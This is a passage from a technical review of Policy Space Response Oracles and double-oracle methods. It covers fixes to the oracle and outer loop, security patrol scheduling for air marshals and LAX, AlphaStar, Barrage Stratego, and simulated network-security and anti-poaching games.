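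Some evidence favours PSRO. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, found it less exploitable than two standard learning methods, DDPG and MADDPG, in three simulated games of continuous movement, such as tag. DDPG and MADDPG are not the entropy-regularised methods that won the 2025 comparison. The paper measured exploitability with trained opponents, taking the best of three for each player.

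### Repairing the oracle

PSRO can fail because its trained responses are poor, or because it trains good responses against unhelpful mixtures. Some recent fixes change how the algorithm produces a response without changing the outer loop.

Ordinary PSRO simulates separate training games for each player. Bighashdel and colleagues instead record one set of games in which every player uses their current mixture, and compute all the players' responses from it. This halves the number of training games when there are two players, and the reduction grows with the number of players.

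The record contains only situations that the current mixtures produce, but a best response may need to take actions that no strategy on the lists takes. In Kuhn poker, which is tiny, the shared record worked almost as well as separate training. In Leduc poker, progress stalled at a higher exploitability. The outer loop was the same in both cases, so the poor responses must have caused the stall.

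To cover more situations, the players sometimes explore while recording. With random moves, an exploration rate of 10% worked best, and rates above 40% were worse than no exploration. It worked better to let each player use the response still in training for half of the moves. In Leduc poker, this came close to ordinary PSRO with half the games, 1 million instead of 2 million over 100 rounds. Training separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million. These results are averages over three runs. The poker responses were computed with a table-based planning method, so the results don't show how well neural networks would learn from a shared record.

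Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that if each response is within δ of the best against the exploring opponents, the final mixtures form a (δ + 2Rp)-Nash equilibrium, where p is the exploration rate and R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. An opponent who behaves differently in a share p of games changes any policy's payoff by at most Rp. The bound includes this change twice, once for the true best response and once for the trained one.

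At the best-performing rate of p = 0.5, the bound is at least R, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also applies a per-move limit to whole games. At p = 0.1, an opponent who makes three moves explores at least once in 27% of games, so the bound should be looser than stated in games with several moves.

A more radical change is to have a language model write the response as a program. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules, a programming interface, and the source code or a summary of the opponent's current policies. They compared three ways of getting a response:

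- taking the model's first program;
- returning a losing program to the model with its score, up to ten times;
- running AlphaEvolve, with a program's payoff against the current mixture as its score.

Each run had 20 rounds. A game was either 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors or 100 hands of Leduc poker, so a program could observe its opponent and adapt. In the final poker test, the opponents were a near-equilibrium strategy, a player that always calls and one that folds whenever possible.

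| Source of responses | Worst average loss in Leduc poker | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| Repeated correction | 9.8 | 43.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.4 | 49.3 |
| PSRO with a neural network | 58.4 | 13.3 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 0.0 | 39.8 |

With the same outer loop, the results improved steadily as the search for a response became more thorough. The programs also won more on average than the near-equilibrium strategy, mainly by winning more against the player who always calls.

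Hennes and colleagues call a player's worst loss to any opponent in the population "within population exploitability", which is a lower bound on true exploitability. In Leduc poker, the largest loss was always to the near-equilibrium player, and losing little to such a player is weak evidence that a strategy is hard to exploit. For example, always playing rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors but loses every round to paper.

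The rock-paper-scissors test used a more demanding set of opponents, 43 programs from past competitions. The AlphaEvolve version lost at most 25 throws net per match on average, though this varied widely between runs. PSRO with a neural network lost 423 to its worst opponent and an average of 109 per match over all 43. This baseline was very weak despite a search over its settings, since throwing at random would have broken even. The language model probably knew rock-paper-scissors strategies from its training data, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. But a version without information about the opponents lost 614 to its worst opponent, so the model needed to be given the current mixture.

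### Repairing the outer loop

Other fixes keep the reinforcement learning but change which responses are added to the lists. Zhang and colleagues use *population exploitability*, the exploitability of the best mixture that a set of lists allows. A response can do very well against the current mixture but hardly improve the lists, so their method, Global PSRO, compares several candidates before adding one.

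1. Choose a set of mixtures over the current lists (16 in Leduc poker), consisting of the restricted equilibrium and random ones.
2. Train one network that takes a mixture as an extra input, so that it learns a response to each.
3. For each candidate response, estimate the population exploitability of the lists with that candidate added. A regret learner adjusts a mixture on the extended list while a second shared network learns to exploit it.
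4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the exploiting response from step 3.

The estimate in step 3 includes a correction for candidates that receive almost no weight in the mixture, since noise could otherwise make a useless candidate look good. The table shows results for 13-card Goofspiel, where all methods had the same number of simulated steps. Gains are averaged over the two players, and each entry is the mean of four runs.

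| Method | 19 million steps | 77 million | 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best rival with a shared network | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The scores at this size come from trained opponents, so they may be too low even though the training budget was large. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, Global PSRO again did better than the other rules for choosing mixtures, but in Kuhn poker ordinary PSRO was sometimes slightly ahead.

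Global PSRO did better than the competing method that shares one network but has no selection step, so sharing a network doesn't explain all of the improvement. Global PSRO also lost most of its advantage when it considered only the restricted equilibrium or picked a candidate at random. Replacing the estimates in step 3 with exact values helped only modestly.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for games of the kind they built to defeat a given rule. With exact oracles, the expected number of additions is at most

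2 + 2S/(1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)),

where S is the number of actions in the equilibrium, K is the number of mixtures tried, and c is a lower limit on the probability that a random mixture reveals a given missing equilibrium action. With S = 1, K = 16 and c = 0.001, this is about 136. The constant c depends on the game, and nothing prevents it from being tiny.

The restricted game can also be a tree, as in XDO, so that players can switch policies during a game. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, build a simplified tree in which each branch stands for a whole trained policy. A player follows the chosen policy until the next decision point in the simplified tree. Adding every new response everywhere would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 decision points after five rounds, so they add each response at M points per player, favouring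 points that play often reaches and where the response gains most.

The main test was a bargaining game, which is not zero-sum. Two players with private valuations divide five to seven items over up to five rounds of offers, and each has a private fallback if the talks fail. The tree version beat ordinary PSRO even with M = 1, and did best with M = 4 and M = 8. Larger values of M spread the same number of simulated games over more combinations, which made the payoff estimates noisier.

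Konicki and colleagues also changed the equilibrium that the new responses train against. A Nash equilibrium may rely on an empty threat, such as walking away from a good offer, because play never reaches the point where the player would have to carry it out. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every self-contained part of the tree. In the bargaining game, training against these equilibria reduced the players' possible gains from deviating faster. The p-value was 0.007 for M = 4 and 0.006 for M = 8 when they scored each round by a Nash equilibrium of the tree. The advantage was less consistent for other values of M. Runs stopped early when the trained responses improved on the current solution by no more than 0.1, a rule that limits ε but not δ.

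### Which part failed in the large games?

These studies show that a weak learner or a slow outer loop can hold PSRO back. Either would have produced high exploitability in the 2025 comparison, so the studies do not explain PSRO's failure there. A partial answer comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who ran 512 rounds of fictitious play with exact best responses on the same games. In ordinary Hex the error fell almost to zero. In the other three board games it was still between 0.10 and 0.29, while the best regret-based methods reached about 0.001 or below.

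Ordinary Hex is a special case because the first player has a fixed plan that always wins. Every strategy for the second player is therefore optimal, and the algorithm only has to find the winning plan. Exact responses were good enough for this even in a simple outer loop, so most PSRO runs probably failed there because of poor training or too few rounds. In the other three games, fictitious play would not have succeeded within 512 rounds even with exact responses. PSRO solves a restricted game instead of averaging, so its outer loop might be faster or slower than that of fictitious play.

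Running double oracle with exact responses on these games would help settle the question. Rudolph and colleagues did not include it among the exact solvers they tested, but their software computes a best response in 11 to 47 seconds, so a hundred rounds should take only hours. If exact double oracle solved the games in a few dozen rounds, the trained responses would be at fault. If it stalled, better training alone would not help.

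The same software could also measure δ directly by computing the exact best response to the current mixture after each PSRO round and comparing its payoff with that of the trained response. These comparisons usually report final exploitability, which combines the errors of all rounds and so cannot be used to identify when training first fell short.

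## Use in patrol scheduling and large board and video games

The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on some commercial flights. It employs thousands of marshals, but tens of thousands of flights depart each day. Even a small version of the problem has too many actions to list, since there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose which 10 of 100 flights to protect. Marshals also have to return home, so each needs a tour of several flights. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues consider 100 flights with up to 100,000 legal tours of three flights each. There are up to 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways to choose tours for ten marshals.

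### Column generation for air marshals

This is a security game, so by Xu's theorem the hard part is the defender's best response. The attacker only chooses a flight, so only the defender's list has to grow. The game need not be zero-sum, and the attacker observes the defender's mixed strategy before choosing, so there is again one linear program for each flight the attacker might choose. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues solve these programs by column generation. Each column is a *joint schedule*, which assigns each marshal a tour or no tour. The dual solution gives every flight a weight, and the oracle returns the legal joint schedule with the largest total weight.

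Jain, Kardeş and colleagues avoid solving a program for every flight by first solving an easier problem in which marshals can spread their coverage almost freely over the flights. Its solution gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses a given flight. The search starts with the flight that has the highest bound and stops once no remaining flight could improve on the best payoff found.

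The oracle treats the choice of tours as a network-flow problem. Each marshal is one unit of flow from a source to a sink, each tour is a path through its flights, and an extra path carries the unused marshals. Each flight can have at most one marshal. The paper's example has five flights, three marshals and the tours {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {1, 5}. Two tours with no flight in common cover four of the five flights, so a third tour would put a second marshal on one of them. One marshal is therefore always unused.

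Without a whole-number requirement, a solver could send half a marshal along each of the five tours and cover every flight with two and a half marshals in total. The flows must therefore be whole numbers, which makes the oracle an integer program.

The algorithm generated few joint schedules in tests on random games. With 200 flights, 1,000 tours of five flights each and ten marshals, it generated 941 on average, although there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the tours. But Krever and colleagues showed that random payoffs can make non-zero-sum games look easier to solve than they are.

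Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues report in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) that the best exact solver for the air-marshal problem handled up to 200 flights, and that a modified version handled 900 in their own experiments. Real schedules are much larger, with about 3,500 international flights leaving the United States on an average day.

### What the security forces used

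The schedules that went into service came from ERASER-C, a program that does not generate columns. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two systems that ran it, ARMOR and IRIS. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR since August 2007 to place road checkpoints and to route dog patrols through the terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot of IRIS on international flights in October 2009.

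ERASER-C computes one coverage probability per target with a mixed-integer program, and the system then draws a schedule that matches those probabilities. This works if every tour consists of one outbound and one return flight, which is how the service used IRIS. It can fail on longer or overlapping tours. In the five-flight example, ERASER-C assigns every flight a coverage probability of 1. With the paper's payoffs of 1 for a covered flight and −5 for an uncovered one, this would give the defender an expected payoff of 1, but the best feasible strategy covers each flight with probability 0.8 and earns −0.2.

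The airport games were also small, with eight terminals and a handful of inbound roads. The deployments are therefore evidence that security forces will accept schedules computed from a game, but they provide almost no evidence about oracle methods.

Much of the practical work was specifying the payoffs. In one test with 2,571 flights, four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 numbers. The developers instead asked officials to score attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers regardless of how many flights there were. Nobody could check these values against actual attacks. According to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), the research team found historical data sorely lacking for its airport and port projects.

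### How they judged the schedules

Jain, Tsai and colleagues relied on several weaker kinds of evidence rather than run a long controlled trial. A trial would have required alternating between old and new schedules for months while everything else relevant to security stayed constant, and attackers who watched the alternation would have behaved differently than under a single policy.

The air marshals' own review concluded that IRIS met their requirements, but the service did not disclose the details. In Los Angeles, outside transportation security experts called ARMOR a key component of the airport's defences. Police officers could change ARMOR's schedules but chose not to, which suggests that they trusted the system.

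Checkpoints found 30 drug-related offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. The number of checkpoints also changed, so ARMOR's schedules may not have caused the increase. Even if they did, that would be little evidence of how well they work against terrorists who study the checkpoints before an attack.

In simulations with the payoffs used for dog patrols, the defender's average payoff was 1.11 with three teams on an optimised schedule and −1.47 with six teams assigned uniformly at random. In simulations on a week of real flight data with invented payoffs, uniform random assignment gave the defender a payoff up to 19% lower than the optimised schedule did.

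Jain, Tsai and colleagues also compared ARMOR with the way officers had scheduled checkpoints by hand. The officers had rotated checkpoints with some random changes but never used the same place on two consecutive days. The researchers imitated this with two simple rules and simulated an attacker who looked for patterns over as many as 100 days. Both rules did worse than ARMOR.

These simulations assume an attacker who behaves as the model predicts. Under that assumption, an optimal schedule cannot do worse than a uniform one with the same number of teams, because the uniform schedule is also a feasible choice. The results show how large the gain would be if the model were right. A laboratory study with human attackers tested the assumption more directly. ARMOR's schedules generally did very well, although people's choices followed patterns that a different defender strategy might have exploited.

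### StarCraft II and Barrage Stratego

Researchers have used trained responses in games much larger than any flight schedule. In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaStar, a program that plays the game. They trained it in a *league*, a population of networks that play against each other.

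The league kept double oracle's growing list of frozen policies and its training of new policies against a mixture of old ones, but it did not use the equilibrium of a restricted game to choose that mixture. The *main agents* played partly against themselves and partly against frozen opponents, meeting more often those they had trouble beating. *Exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and frozen copies of them joined the list. Three main agents and nine exploiters, all starting from networks that had learned to imitate human games, trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

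In online matches against people, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with each of StarCraft II's three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how well a best response would do against AlphaStar. The rating averages over opponents who mostly had no chance to study it, and a best response might use a plan that none of them tried.

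Barrage Stratego is a short version of the board game Stratego in which each side has eight pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. Its game tree has roughly 10⁵⁰ nodes. In 2020 McAleer, Lanier and colleagues trained a program for it with *Pipeline PSRO*, which stays closer to double oracle than AlphaStar's league does. It still solves the restricted game and trains against its equilibrium, but it trains several new policies at once. The policies are in a fixed order, and each one trains against the equilibrium of all the policies below it. When the lowest policy still training stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and adds a new policy at the top. Each policy higher in the order has therefore already done much of its training by the time it becomes the lowest.

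The resulting program beat all four existing Barrage Stratego programs, winning about 71% of its games against them on average. This shows that it was the strongest program at the time, but results against four opponents, none of them trained to beat it, give only a weak lower bound on its exploitability.

Zhang and Sandholm cite both games as successes of the double-oracle approach and say that in practice it needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games with too many states to enumerate. This does not mean that so few rounds are enough to reach an approximate equilibrium. Most of the PSRO runs by Rudolph and colleagues stayed highly exploitable even on 3 × 3 boards, although those runs had far less training than the two programs here.

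### Recent simulated applications

In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) train attackers and defenders in a simulator that imitates the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign, on computer networks with 10 to 10,000 devices. A learned response that considers every device at every step becomes too slow on a large network, so a second neural network scores the devices and the response acts on only a few of them. This number grows with the logarithm of the computer network's size and is four for 10,000 devices.

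Lanier and Vorobeychik show that the loss from ignoring the other devices is at most the worst loss at any single step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. They use γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100 times the worst single-step loss. The bound also assumes that the value of each action is known exactly.

The experiments ran 10 to 15 rounds of double oracle with two random seeds per method and compared methods by the players' average payoff per device. With 1,000 devices, the proposed method scored 0.140 with its filter and 0.070 without it. With 10,000 devices, the scores were 0.010 and 0.006.

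These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines the game as zero-sum, so the two players' payoffs should average to zero, but the reported averages are positive. Even if the simulator's rewards are not zero-sum, a higher average payoff does not mean that either player is closer to a best response. The payoff levelled off after about three rounds, which Lanier and Vorobeychik take as a sign of convergence, but this also happens when the learner is too weak.

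In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) study a game in which the error is easier to bound. Attackers move through a street map towards flags, and defenders try to intercept them. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, such as chasing the nearest attacker, but the defending side can change how each of them acts by hiding parts of the map from it. With two defenders and 200 locations, there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to do this, and a network trained by reinforcement learning searches for a good one. The attacking side has only three scripted behaviours to choose from, so its oracle tries all three.

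On the 200-location map, the average number of captures over ten random starting positions fell from 1.40 with the full map visible to 0.65. Hiding random parts of the map gave 1.49, so the improvement came from the search. The attacker's oracle is exact apart from simulation error, so the defenders' result is guaranteed, up to that error, against all three behaviours. The defenders' oracle is learned, so nobody knows how much better they could do unless they reach zero captures, which no strategy can improve on. One run on the 200-location map went from two captures to zero.

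The guarantee does not cover a fourth behaviour. In that run, each attacker behaviour received the largest share of the attacker's mixture when it first entered the restricted game. Frost and colleagues took this as a sign that the defence had adapted too closely to earlier attackers.

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses double oracle to plan ranger patrols against poachers. A generative model first learns to predict poaching from past records. Because the prediction may be wrong, the planner plays against an imaginary opponent who can change the predicted distribution of poaching by up to a fixed distance. The opponent's best response multiplies the probability of each poaching pattern by a factor that grows exponentially with the harm the pattern does under the current patrols.

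The paper proves that with enough samples, the method stops after finitely many rounds and is very likely to return an approximate equilibrium. The required number of samples rises steeply with each round. The experiments used 500 samples throughout, so the proof does not cover them.

The tests used 2010 to 2021 records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, along with synthetic data. The score was the gap between a patrol plan and the best plan for the poaching that actually occurred. Compared with a planner that treated the prediction as correct, double oracle reduced the average gap by 62% to 74% and the worst gap by 59% to 79%. It also beat a planner that allowed for prediction errors but alternated between improving the patrols and worsening the poaching, so the double-oracle loop itself seems to have helped.

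All of these results came from replaying past data. The park records contain only the illegal activity that rangers detected, and they cannot show how poachers would have responded to the new patrols.
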